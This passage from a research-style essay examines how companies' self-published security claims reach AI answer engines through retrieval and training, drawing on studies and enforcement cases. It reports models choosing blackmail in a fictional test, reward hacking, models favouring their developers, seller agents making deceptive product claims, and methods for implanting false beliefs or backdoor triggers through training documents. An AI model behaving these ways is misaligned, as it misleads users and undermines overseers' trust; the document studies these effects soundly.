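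Keeping a label in the context doesn't guarantee that the model will use it well. In Bronder's first run, Claude adopted the false code in 15 of 24 trials when the record was labeled "unchecked" and carried caution notices, compared with 14 of 24 when the record was plain. In another 12 trials per version, the code happened to be correct, and Claude used it 11 times with the plain record but only 3 times with the labeled one. Claude had no way to know which codes were correct, so it makes sense to combine the trials, which show it following the plain record in 25 of 36 and the labeled one in 18 of 36. The label may have made Claude somewhat more cautious in general, though the sample is too small to be sure, but it couldn't help Claude tell true codes from false ones.

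Attribution can also disappear after the first answer. Bronder describes a hypothetical agent that saves an unchecked conclusion to its memory and later retrieves it as an official-looking record. A buyer's agent could similarly read the vendor's claim that "we encrypt all backups," save it as "backups: encrypted," and later retrieve a note that looks like an established fact.

### When the company's word is enough

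A model is often right to defer to a company. The company sets its own prices, so its current price list is usually better evidence than a news article from last year. It knows where its offices are and has little reason to lie about them. It knows its product's features better than most reviewers do, and customers will complain if an advertised feature is missing. An answer engine that distrusted every self-published claim would give worse answers to many everyday questions.

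Experiments support this. Earlier studies of shopping agents include an audit by Allouah and colleagues (2025) and Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace (2025). In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out that most such studies use simulated goods whose quality the researchers set. Tang and Bai's team instead ran 20 real data-collection tools, ten for Amazon and ten for Instagram, to see what each could do. Buyer agents running on Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol then chose a tool for each of 360 questions per platform, based only on the sellers' descriptions.

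On Amazon, when the agents had the vendors' original descriptions, 87% to 89% of the tools they picked could answer the question. Random choice would have given 28%, and a perfect buyer 98%. The descriptions were very useful even though every vendor had an interest in being chosen.

The researchers then let AI agents, whose only goal was to be chosen more often, rewrite the descriptions over 19 rounds. Under all five seller models, the descriptions began claiming more features, including some that the tools usually failed to deliver. With four of the models, the exaggeration stayed mild and buyers did about as well as before. The more detailed feature lists helped them in many cases.

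With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the seller, about half of the claims in a description did not appear in the tool's own sample output. Sellers of weak tools copied the descriptions of good ones until buyers could no longer tell the tools apart. The buyers then usually took whichever tool came first in a randomly ordered list, and their success on Amazon fell to about 30%. Adding one sentence that asked the sellers to claim only what their tools returned made the exaggeration mild again. The same buyer models trusted the sellers throughout, so whether that trust helped them depended on how honest the sellers were.

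Tang and colleagues connect this collapse to the economic theory of cheap talk. If a claim costs nothing to make, buyers can't check it, and every seller gains from making it, then good and bad sellers will all make it and it will carry no information. Prices and addresses don't fit this description, because a false one soon causes trouble for the company. Neither does a vendor's claim to use TLS 1.2, since anyone who connects to its server can test which versions it accepts. A claim about backup encryption fits much better, because buyers have no similar test. The vendor's page may state both claims in the same sentence, but the purchasing manager has far more reason to believe the one about TLS.

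## How published claims enter a model's training

Developers discard most of what crawlers collect, so the vendor's claim about its backups must pass several rounds of selection before it can enter a model's weights. They publish little about how they choose what to keep, so the evidence comes mainly from open datasets and small experiments, and it is indirect for commercial models.

### From a web page to training text

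Crawlers can read only what a site lets them open, so they collect a vendor's marketing pages but not the audit reports it keeps behind a login. Companies give their marketing away, but independent sources can be hard to reach. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *State media control influences large language models* that traditional publishers of high-quality content are restricting access to it, while governments give theirs away.

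Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, followed the later steps with open data. They began with 1.64 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from Common Crawl. They used simple rules to remove noisy pages and also removed repeated text, which left 200 billion tokens, or about 12%. A small classifier then sorted these pages by format. Its labels matched those of a much larger model in about 92% of the cases where the larger model was confident.

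Developers often apply a quality filter next. Wettig and colleagues examined two, each of which kept the 30 billion tokens it scored highest. FineWeb-Edu rates educational value, and DCLM-fasttext looks for text that resembles a reference set made up mostly of GPT-4 conversations. The table shows what share of the text came from formats that companies often use:

| Type of page | Before quality filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
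|---|---|---|---|
| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Organizations' news, including press releases | 3.4% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| Organizations' "about" pages | 1.7% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| Customer support | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Legal notices, including privacy policies | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| FAQ pages | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Total | 18.4% | 9.4% | 5.0% |

The totals are only a rough guide to corporate text. They include pages from universities, government agencies and charities, but leave out company pages that the classifier put under other formats, such as ranked lists (about 3% in all three columns).

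Since each filter kept 15% of the tokens, FineWeb-Edu must have kept only about 5% of the text on product pages, and DCLM-fasttext about 4%. But DCLM-fasttext kept roughly a third of the text on FAQ pages, perhaps because questions and answers look like chatbot conversations. A vendor that rewrites its security page as an FAQ for answer engines may unintentionally make the page more likely to enter training data.

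Neither filter checks whether a page is true. FineWeb-Edu kept more than half of the text in encyclopedia-style articles, and according to the study's labeling guidelines, an organization's "about" page can resemble such an article while being unverified and self-promotional. A vendor's claim therefore probably has a better chance of passing the filters in a calm explanatory article than on a sales page.

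Finally, the developer decides how much of each kind of text to use. Wettig and colleagues trained hundreds of small models on different mixtures and used the results to predict which mixture would produce the best scores on two standard tests, one of knowledge and one of common sense. That mixture cut product pages to 5.3% and organizations' news to 0.6%. This gives developers a reason to remove corporate text even if all of it is honest.

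Filtering by the publisher's interests seems to be less common. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a pipeline that filters out Russian state propaganda, and the model's developers know of no earlier use of this approach in training language models.

### Copies and variety

Deduplication can remove a press release that appears word for word on 50 finance sites, but is less effective against 50 slightly different versions. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) found that a near-copy can contribute up to 80% as much as an exact copy to a model's memorization of a passage. At that rate, the 50 versions would count as much as 40 exact copies. They also found near-copies throughout real training data, even after deduplication.

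Memorization of repeated text depends mostly on wording, not meaning. "AES-256 at rest" appears on so many vendors' pages that a model will probably learn the phrase even if it retains nothing about any particular vendor. Near-copies will likely become more common as companies use models to draft more of their text.

A model needs more varied text to learn to use a fact than to recall it. Slocum and colleagues tested this by training Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic documents containing false facts, keeping the number of documents at 40,000 while changing how varied they were. Paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as varied documents when the researchers asked directly about the fact, but varied documents worked much better when the model had to apply it. For example, a model that has learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F should use the higher temperature in code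 for a smart oven and account for it when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.

Repeating a sentence across a vendor's FAQ, security page and press release might teach a model to say that the vendor encrypts its backups. Documentation, case studies and customer discussions that mention the encryption would be more likely to affect the model's answer to a less direct question, such as how much damage a stolen backup could do.

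### How many documents a false belief takes

Slocum and colleagues also trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. Belief in the false facts typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. Stating the fact consistently and directly mattered much more than making the documents look realistic.

Implausible claims needed more documents. Across 24 false facts, the probability that a model gave the false version before training explained nearly 60% of the variation in most measures of success. For plausible claims, repeating a smaller set of documents worked about as well as using many different ones. But for an implausible claim about a comment in computer code, cutting the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000 while keeping the amount of training the same reduced belief from 80% to 50%.

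Writing 40,000 documents cost $16 to $80, depending on the model used. Getting them into a commercial model's training data would be much harder. In the corpus that Wettig and colleagues studied, only about 18,500 web domains had more than 1,000 documents, while 14.7 million had fewer. A small vendor's site would almost certainly have fewer, and most of its pages wouldn't mention backups. Commercial developers may use far more text, and other sites may copy the claim, but 2,000 documents about one vendor's backups is still a lot.

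These numbers don't apply directly to ordinary web pages. The synthetic documents made up half of the training text, whereas a vendor's pages would be a tiny fraction of a commercial corpus. But unlike many of the false facts, the vendor's claim wouldn't have to displace anything the model already knew.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that such concentrated training also leaves detectable traces in a model's internal activity. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that training on 10,000 documents about one false fact made a small model worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as the "Ondari River". A few company pages scattered through a huge corpus would probably have neither effect.

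Research in 2025 showed that a small, nearly constant number of poisoned documents can plant a hidden trigger, a particular phrase that changes a model's behavior, in models of very different sizes. A belief differs from a trigger in that it should hold when the question is reworded. A trigger is also easier to plant than a belief because the rest of the training text usually gives the model no other way to respond to that phrase.

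### Evidence from state media

The best evidence on ordinary published text concerns governments. Waight and colleagues argue that any large institution, including a company, can influence models by making its text easy to collect, but they tested this mainly on China.

The researchers compared about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or curated with the Chinese-language part of CulturaX, an open training dataset. They found long matching passages in 3.1 million documents, which was 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share with such passages ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword.

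Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news domains. A developer that blocked those domains would have missed most of the copied text. Similarly, if a developer removed a company's own website from a corpus, the corpus could still contain the company's press releases and sponsored articles from other sites.

Commercial models were probably trained on the state's text too. When the researchers gave them the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases, the models completed 3% to almost 10% of the phrases correctly.

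Waight and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B further on different sets of Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 state-scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favorable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same topics and ordinary Chinese web text also made the answers more favorable, but less so. This is good evidence that the scripted content had an effect beyond that of its language and subject.

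The evidence on commercial models is weaker because the researchers couldn't change how those models were trained. In a blinded comparison, Waight and colleagues had nine annotators rate answers to the same political questions in Chinese and English. The annotators considered the Chinese answer more favorable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. State media could explain this, but so could other differences between Chinese and English text. The researchers rely on the combined evidence of six studies.

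A government can publish its own account and censor criticism, while few companies can censor their critics. A vendor with 30 employees may not need to, since hardly anyone has written about it. A single type of publisher can matter a lot when there is little other text, as in low-resource languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media made up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur. But these studies measured favorable tone or the amount of state media. They didn't test whether a model believed a specific claim, so they don't show how easily a vendor could teach a model a claim about its own backups.

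### Can a model learn to discount a source?

A model can discount a claim it learned in training only if training also taught it something about the source.

Labeling a document as false may not stop a model from believing it. In a small, informal test described in *gabeorosan's shortform* on LessWrong, the warning "The document below is false" had little effect on what models believed after fine-tuning. Attributing the document to a known fiction author, or adding a credible expert's denial, reduced belief significantly. gabeorosan's explanation is that these framings are closer to what a model has seen in its earlier training. If that's right, a "sponsored" label might also help, since such labels are common on the web, but the test didn't include one.

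Slocum and colleagues varied who appeared to support the false facts. It made no difference whether the documents named well-known people and institutions, named believable fictional ones or removed all affiliations. Using everyday language instead of technical language did weaken belief on some measures. In this setting, technical wording seems to have mattered more than the source's reputation. That would favor a vendor that writes confidently about encryption.

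*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason for more optimism. If a model learns that one source's statements usually fit its other training data and another's usually don't, it may later learn more from the first source. This may be compatible with the result from synthetic documents, because the documents about each fact all supported the same falsehood and so gave the model no basis for treating some sources as less reliable than others.

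To learn which sources to trust, a model needs evidence of whether their past claims were accurate. Its training text may contain that evidence for claims that customers can check, such as prices, but rarely for claims about backup encryption, which they usually can't check.

Adding a page's web address to the training text would at least identify the publisher. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Gao and colleagues found that such source information improves pretraining, the main stage of training on large amounts of text. They also discuss Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments on invented biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li argued that markers on good documents help a model recognize high-quality sources, much as web addresses could.

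*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) compared several kinds of labels for training text. A model trained with web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match the test results of a standard model trained on 100 billion. Quality scores and labels for topic or format made no noticeable difference. This suggests that web addresses contain useful information, but better results on general tests don't show that a model has learned to discount the claims a vendor makes about itself.

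*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages to show that training with source labels can also make models worse at inferring a text's hidden characteristics from a short passage. A model that relied on web addresses to recognize marketing might miss it when it is quoted without the address.

Training can teach a model to stop mentioning where a claim came from. Sutradhar and Roger trained Qwen3-8B on documents about 10,000 false facts, placing a tag that stated the relevant fact before each document. They then put new false facts in the tag and asked simple questions. The trained model treated those facts as its own knowledge 86% of the time, compared with 9% for the original model. The method worked less well for events after the model's knowledge cutoff, which the model more often attributed to the prompt. Models may also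 retain an attribution such as "the vendor says" more easily when they have no other information about the vendor.

### Has GEO content reached a commercial model's weights?

No published study appears to have traced ordinary GEO content into the weights of a production model. There is evidence that a model's stored knowledge of brands affects its answers. *What Drives AI Citations?* found no supporting page for 46% of ChatGPT's brand mentions. In controlled experiments, brand names also changed how ChatGPT ranked products described with identical facts. But well-known brands have usually had years of news coverage, reviews and customer comments, so these results don't show that the stored knowledge came from GEO content.

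The experiments that published invented topics online ended within weeks, so they can't settle the question either. Researchers would have to publish distinctive claims about many invented products, keep a matched set of claims offline, and wait for developers to release models trained on newer data. They could then ask the models about both sets with search turned off. If the models reproduced more of the published claims than the offline ones, training would be the likely cause.

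A negative result would be harder to interpret. The crawler might have missed the pages, a filter might have removed them, or the model might have trained on them without learning the claims. Researchers could tell which of these happened if the model's training data were open, but they usually couldn't for ChatGPT.

### Developers' documents about their own models

AI developers don't face this uncertainty, because they choose the training text. Anthropic trains Claude on documents about how Claude should behave. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes synthetic documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of the character and values it wants Claude to have) and stories about AI systems that behave well. The researchers say they have applied the post's techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

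In one experiment, training on a large set of these documents and stories reduced how often a model chose blackmail in a fictional test from 65% to 19%. The benefits of training on the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards. In tests of factual knowledge about the constitution, documents worked better than conversations containing the same information.

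Some of the experimental documents said that Anthropic wants Claude to have a certain trait, while others said that Claude tends to have it. The first kind states the company's aims, and the second makes a claim about its product. Training on the second kind can help make the claim true, whereas training a model on a vendor's claim that it encrypts its backups doesn't affect whether the backups are encrypted.

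A model can also learn a description without fully applying it to itself. Even Claude Opus 4.5 answered differently when the researchers asked what "you" believe than when they asked what Claude believes. Its account of Claude's character is therefore not enough to show how it will behave.

Other experiments also found that descriptions can affect behavior. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about different specifications, which describe how a model should behave. The models could then adopt different values after identical alignment training. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, reported preliminary evidence that training on documents about Claude's tendency to exploit flaws in a task's scoring could make that behavior more or less common, even when the documents didn't demonstrate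 it.

This work is good evidence that a company's documents can enter a production model's weights and influence the model. But those documents mainly concern the model's conduct, so the work shows little about what a model learns from the developer's claims about its own security or testing, let alone whether those claims are accurate.

### Do models favor their developers?

If developers' texts made models too favorable toward the companies that built them, the models might treat bad news about those companies leniently. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested for this in a preregistered experiment, fixing their hypotheses and methods in advance. They asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 prompt templates. Other models scored how favorable the answers were, without being told which company's model had written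 them.

A simple average would be misleading, because some models are more positive about everything and some stories are less damaging than others. Finke and Casper therefore fitted the model

Y = μ + α + β + γ + ν + θχ + ε

where Y is the favorability score and μ is the overall average. The next four terms adjust for the model, the story, the judge and the prompt, and ε is the remaining error. χ is ½ when the story is about the model's own developer and −½ otherwise, so θ measures the extra favor a model shows its developer. A value of 1 would mean completely favorable answers about the developer and completely unfavorable ones about everyone else.

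| Developer | Estimated favoritism (θ) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

The first four results are strong evidence of favoritism, but the effects are modest, ranging from about 0.6 points for xAI to 0.14 for OpenAI on the judges' five-point scale. A user would be unlikely to notice the smaller effects in a single conversation.

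The newest models from these four companies showed the least favoritism. They may have become fairer, but they may also have become better at recognizing tests. In at least 23 answers, all about stories that broke after their knowledge cutoff, two Claude models suggested that the user might be testing them. In one, Claude said the user might be checking whether it would accept fabricated documents that made Anthropic look bad. Treating real stories as possible tests could have made Claude more likely to dismiss them, which would have increased the measured favoritism.

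*Value Leakage* (2026) found different results on a forecasting task. It asked models how likely large language models were to lead to artificial general intelligence by 2035, using a post tagged with different companies' names. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 did not favor OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a probability about 3.9% lower when the tag named Google. These findings don't contradict those of Finke and Casper, because making a forecast is a different task from excusing a scandal.

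Favoritism also doesn't have to come from training text about the developer. Finke and Casper consider three explanations. A company may have trained or instructed its models to protect its reputation, it may have caused the behavior by accident (for example, by training on employees' writing), or a model may have developed the goal on its own. Their experiment can't distinguish among these.

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) provides evidence for a simpler influence. When researchers told models that they were a different company's model, the models came to prefer that company. They even preferred Ramp AI, a fictional company, when told that they were its fictional model, Kingo, so training text about the company could not have caused the preference. Repeating the news experiment with false identities would help show how much of the favoritism depends on the identity a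 model is given.

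## How often security and safety claims match practice

A vendor's encryption claim can pass through retrieval or training without any distortion and still be false, because it was wrong on the vendor's own page. Few researchers have compared companies' claims with their actual security, most of which is private. Without such comparisons, a reader has to judge a claim largely by how much checking stands behind it:

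| What stands behind the claim | Example | Who could have caught an error |
|---|---|---|
| Bare statement | "We encrypt all backups" on a security page | Only the vendor's own staff |
| Self-assessment | The vendor's answers to a buyer's questionnaire about backups | The buyer, if the answers are specific |
| Outside audit | An auditor's test of the backup encryption | The auditor, within the agreed scope |
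| Regulator's finding | A decision by an agency or court on whether the claim was true | Investigators who can demand internal documents |

The ranking is rough. A detailed self-assessment can be more useful than an audit that didn't cover the backups. A regulator's accusation also deserves much less weight than a finding, since the company may have a good answer to it.

### What a SOC 2 report covers

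When a software vendor mentions an outside audit, it often means SOC 2. In a SOC 2 audit, an accounting firm gives an opinion on whether the vendor has described its system fairly and designed its controls well enough to meet criteria set by the American Institute of CPAs. For a Type II report, the firm also tests whether the controls worked throughout the period under review. The criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity (whether the system handles data correctly), confidentiality and privacy, but only security is mandatory.

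The criteria set goals and mostly leave the methods to the vendor. For example, they call for protection against unauthorized access but don't require vendors to encrypt every backup. A vendor that encrypts its backups and one that relies on strict limits on who can reach them could both get a clean opinion.

A clean report could therefore leave the hospital's purchasing manager without an answer about backups. The vendor may have defined its system to exclude older backups, or it may store them with a cloud provider whose controls the report excludes, an arrangement auditors call a carve-out. Customers may have to switch on encryption themselves. The auditor usually tests only a sample, and can give a clean opinion despite some failed tests if the vendor met the criteria overall. The period the report covers may also have ended nine months ago.

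The manager would need to check the SOC 2 report to see whether the system description includes the backups, whether encryption is among the listed controls, and what the auditor found when testing it. The phrase "SOC 2 compliant" on a web page doesn't provide any of this information. An answer engine will usually find only the phrase, because the report is rarely public.

### The SolarWinds Security Statement

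SolarWinds sells software for managing computer networks. In late 2017 it put a Security Statement on its website that covered much of what trust centers cover now. Three years later, the company disclosed that attackers had hidden malicious code in updates to its Orion software, in a breach known as Sunburst. In October 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what public companies tell investors, sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown.

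The SEC alleged that the Security Statement described a much safer company than the one employees were describing to each other. According to its complaint, Brown had warned in internal presentations that critical assets were very vulnerable and that access to critical systems was inappropriate. Later in the case, the SEC agreed to a joint statement of undisputed facts, which Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SolarWinds Dismissed* (2025) summarizes. These facts look rather different from the original allegations:

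| Subject | What the Security Statement claimed | What the SEC alleged in 2023 | What the SEC later accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employees got only the access they needed | SolarWinds routinely gave employees administrator rights they didn't need | SolarWinds did assign access by role |
| Passwords | The company enforced complex passwords | Some passwords were weak, including "solarwinds123" | It did enforce password complexity |
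| Software development | The company followed a secure development process | It had not followed that process consistently | It did carry out vulnerability, regression and penetration tests, as well as product security assessments |
| Overall framework | The company followed the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, a US government guide | Internal assessments had found serious gaps | It did use the framework |

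The entries in the last two columns can both be true. A company can have a system for assigning access by role and still give many people too much access. It can assess itself against the NIST framework and get poor results. The Security Statement didn't indicate how consistently SolarWinds followed the practices it described. If a model reduces such a statement to "yes, the company has access controls," its answer omits the same information.

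Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds in July 2024, but the fraud claim about the Security Statement survived. The court held that the SEC had plausibly alleged that the statement was false and misleading, at least on access controls and passwords, and that this mattered to investors. According to Mondaq's *SEC Dismisses Cyber Disclosure Case Against SolarWinds and CISO*, the court considered the company's other public statements before the attack to be puffery, meaning praise too vague to support a fraud claim. It also found that the company's December 2020 filings about the attack were not misleading.

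At that stage a US judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would break the law, so the judge did not find that the statement was false. SolarWinds and Brown asked the court in April 2025 to rule for them without a trial, and the SEC opposed this in June, according to Winston & Strawn's *SEC and SolarWinds Litigation Dismissed Following Joint Stipulation*. The two sides told the judge on July 2 that they had settled in principle, but they never completed the settlement.

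On November 20, 2025, the SEC, SolarWinds and Timothy G. Brown agreed to dismiss the SEC's case with prejudice, so the agency can't bring the same claims again. Neither side admitted wrongdoing. In its notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the SEC calls the decision an exercise of "its discretion" that doesn't necessarily reflect its position on other matters. Sivesind (2025), in *The Sun Sets on the SolarWinds Lawsuit by the SEC*, reports that SolarWinds called the outcome a "vindication."

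That goes somewhat too far, because no court decided whether the Security Statement was accurate. But the agreed facts are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the accusation, that SolarWinds had invented its security practices. An answer engine that retrieved only news stories from 2023 would give a reader the allegations but none of this information.

### Zoom and GoDaddy

In November 2020, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive claims to consumers, announced a settlement with Zoom over the company's claim that it protected video meetings with end-to-end, 256-bit encryption. End-to-end encryption means that only the participants hold the keys. The FTC alleged that Zoom kept keys that could have let it access the meetings and used weaker encryption than it had promised.

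Zoom had also told some customers that it encrypted recordings as soon as a meeting ended, but the FTC's complaint alleged that it left some of them unencrypted on its servers for up to 60 days. Such a claim is very difficult for customers to check. The claim about encrypting meetings was easier for outsiders to investigate, and journalists had challenged it months before the settlement. Zoom then acknowledged that it had used "end-to-end" differently from most people, but denied any intent to deceive.

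In January 2025, the FTC announced a case against GoDaddy, which had promoted the security of its web hosting on its websites and in emails and advertisements. The FTC alleged that since 2018 the company had failed to take ordinary precautions, such as keeping track of its software and updates, monitoring for security threats and using multi-factor authentication. Attackers broke into its hosting systems several times between 2019 and 2022. The FTC finalized its order in May 2025.

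Both settlements require a security program and regular outside assessments, which should make the companies' later claims somewhat more reliable than a bare statement. But neither company admitted the allegations, and none of the three cases, including SolarWinds, ended with a contested ruling that a security claim was false. Zoom's acknowledgment about the word "end-to-end" came closest.

### Why enforcement cases don't give a rate

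A buyer can't use these cases to estimate what share of security claims is false, because regulators don't pick companies at random. SolarWinds and GoDaddy had both suffered serious breaches, and Zoom had become one of the world's best-known products during the pandemic. If a small vendor leaves its backups unencrypted but nobody steals them, it will probably never hear from a regulator.

The number of cases is also a poor guide to how often claims are false. Three cases would suggest about 30 false claims if one false claim in ten leads to a case, but about 3,000 if one in a thousand does. Nobody knows that proportion, and calculating a rate would also require the number of true claims.

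The court dismissed SolarWinds' broader assurances as puffery, so a company that promises only "industry-leading security" is less likely to lose a case than one that promises end-to-end encryption. Enforcement records could therefore make specific claims look less reliable than vague ones, even though a specific claim is usually better evidence.

To estimate how often security and safety claims match practice, researchers would ideally take a random sample of vendors, list their claims and inspect their systems. Tang and colleagues did something similar by running 20 data-collection tools and comparing the results with the sellers' descriptions. Anyone could run those tools, but hardly any vendor would let a researcher inspect its backups. The closest existing studies of security and safety have examined a defined group of companies or documents rather than cases exposed by scandals, and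 they mostly measure what companies disclose.

### What vendors tell governments about their AI

Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues studied a form that US state and local governments use when they buy AI systems in *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026). The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 public-sector organizations, created the form, called the AI FactSheet, to help agencies decide whether a product is suitable and safe. It has 23 open-ended questions on subjects such as training data, performance and bias. The coalition keeps a registry of completed forms, many of them public, but mainly checks them for completeness rather than accuracy.

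The researchers examined 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two reviewers scored the answers from 1 to 3 with a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group. The vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, but only 16 of the 39 FactSheets got the top score for this. Twenty-two got the lowest score for their answers about training data. One vendor wrote that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods", and another that it had used "tens of thousands of images."

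Twenty-one FactSheets contained no performance results. Eighteen of these mentioned a way of measuring performance but didn't give a number. Some other vendors gave numbers, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", but didn't describe the test, so the numbers can't be interpreted. None of the reported evaluations used a public dataset. Some vendors answered the question about performance with a business benefit, such as a 70% to 90% reduction in the time needed to write a report.

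Vendors left things out for several reasons. Some saw the form as advertising, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. They worried that competitors could obtain their answers through public records requests. Many had also built their products on another company's model and didn't know what data had gone into it. A missing answer is therefore weak evidence of bad practice.

The FactSheets were poor tools for comparing products or judging their risks, but officials could use them to ask better questions. For example, one vendor wrote that it manages bias through mandatory human review, so an official could ask who does the reviewing and what they look for. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend combining the FactSheets with independent audits, pilot projects and the experiences of other governments that have bought the product. They also advise the coalition not to base a quality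 certification on the FactSheets alone. Agencies already use SOC 2 and ISO certificates as a shortcut to judge a vendor's general practices, but the researchers note that no comparable certificate covers an AI model's behavior or bias.

One city privacy specialist said that a vendor gave a frank, imperfect answer because the vendor felt safe in the relationship. This suggests that vendors are more open in conversation than in public documents. If so, the public text available to an answer engine will tend to be the most guarded version of what a vendor knows.

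The study is limited because the vendors all chose to fill in the form, often to join the coalition or sell to its members, and the researchers worked in partnership with the coalition's leaders. The researchers measured how informative the answers were but did not check whether they were true. The results are therefore good evidence that self-assessments leave out important information, but they don't show how often the claims are false.

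### AI companies' promises to the White House

The same difficulty makes it hard to hold AI developers to their promises. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights from theft and reporting on safety. Nobody set up a system to monitor whether the companies kept them.

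Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They looked for public documents from each of the 16 companies showing that it had met each indicator by the end of 2024. They searched by hand and also asked Perplexity what each company had done, then reviewed the pages it linked to. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 75.6%. The whole team settled the rest.

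The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, while Apple came last with 13%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for the largest developers, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the others.

The scores varied even more by subject. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but 17% fits the individual scores it reports.) The highest average was 92%, for labeling AI-generated audio and images, but many of the companies got full credit automatically because they didn't make models that generate either. The eight that did averaged 84%.

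The 53% reflects the public evidence that Wang and colleagues found, so it shouldn't be read as the share of promises that companies kept. The figure could be too low because the researchers gave a zero whenever they couldn't find enough evidence, although most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish any. A company may have good reasons not to describe in detail how it protects its weights. The figure could also be too high because the researchers relied on the companies' own documents and excluded news reports, leaks and outside analysis. A company could therefore have earned a point for a practice that existed mainly on paper. The researchers also gave credit for positive steps even when a company's other behavior conflicted with them.

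The score is best understood as a measure of public evidence. From the promises alone, a buyer or an AI model might infer that all 16 companies that pledged to protect their model weights had similar safeguards, but 11 of them had published nothing that the researchers considered sufficient.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of outside experts grades companies on their safety practices, using public information and the companies' answers to a survey. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI shared the best grade among eight companies, a C+. The panel compared the companies with its own idea of good practice rather than with their promises, so a company could get a poor grade without having broken a promise.

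### The dispute over Anthropic's safety claims

Anthropic, which presents itself as a company focused on safety, faced a public fight over its promises in November 2026. On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls the company "not a safe AI company." The signatories include AI safety researchers and people who want AI built as fast as possible. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, count more than 1,000 signatories by November 24.

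*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports three main charges by CAIS against Anthropic. CAIS accused the company of warning about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, while presenting it to investors as an advantage. It also accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills and dropping its unilateral commitments to pause.

The last charge can be compared with Anthropic's own documents. In September 2023 the company published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied more capable models to stricter safeguards. GovAI, a research center unconnected with the coalition behind the FactSheets, says in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped that pledge, according to Semafor's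 *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, which also reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead."

Anthropic (2026) gave a longer explanation when it announced the new version. It had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which made it difficult to argue that the risk was low but didn't prove that it was high. Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Anthropic also said that one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards planned for later models, and cited a report by the research organization RAND that described protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible."

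Anthropic considered defining those later safeguards to be easy to meet, but decided this would defeat the policy's purpose. Instead, it separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "nonbinding", and to grade its own progress. It also promised to publish risk reports every three to six months and to have outside experts review them in certain circumstances.

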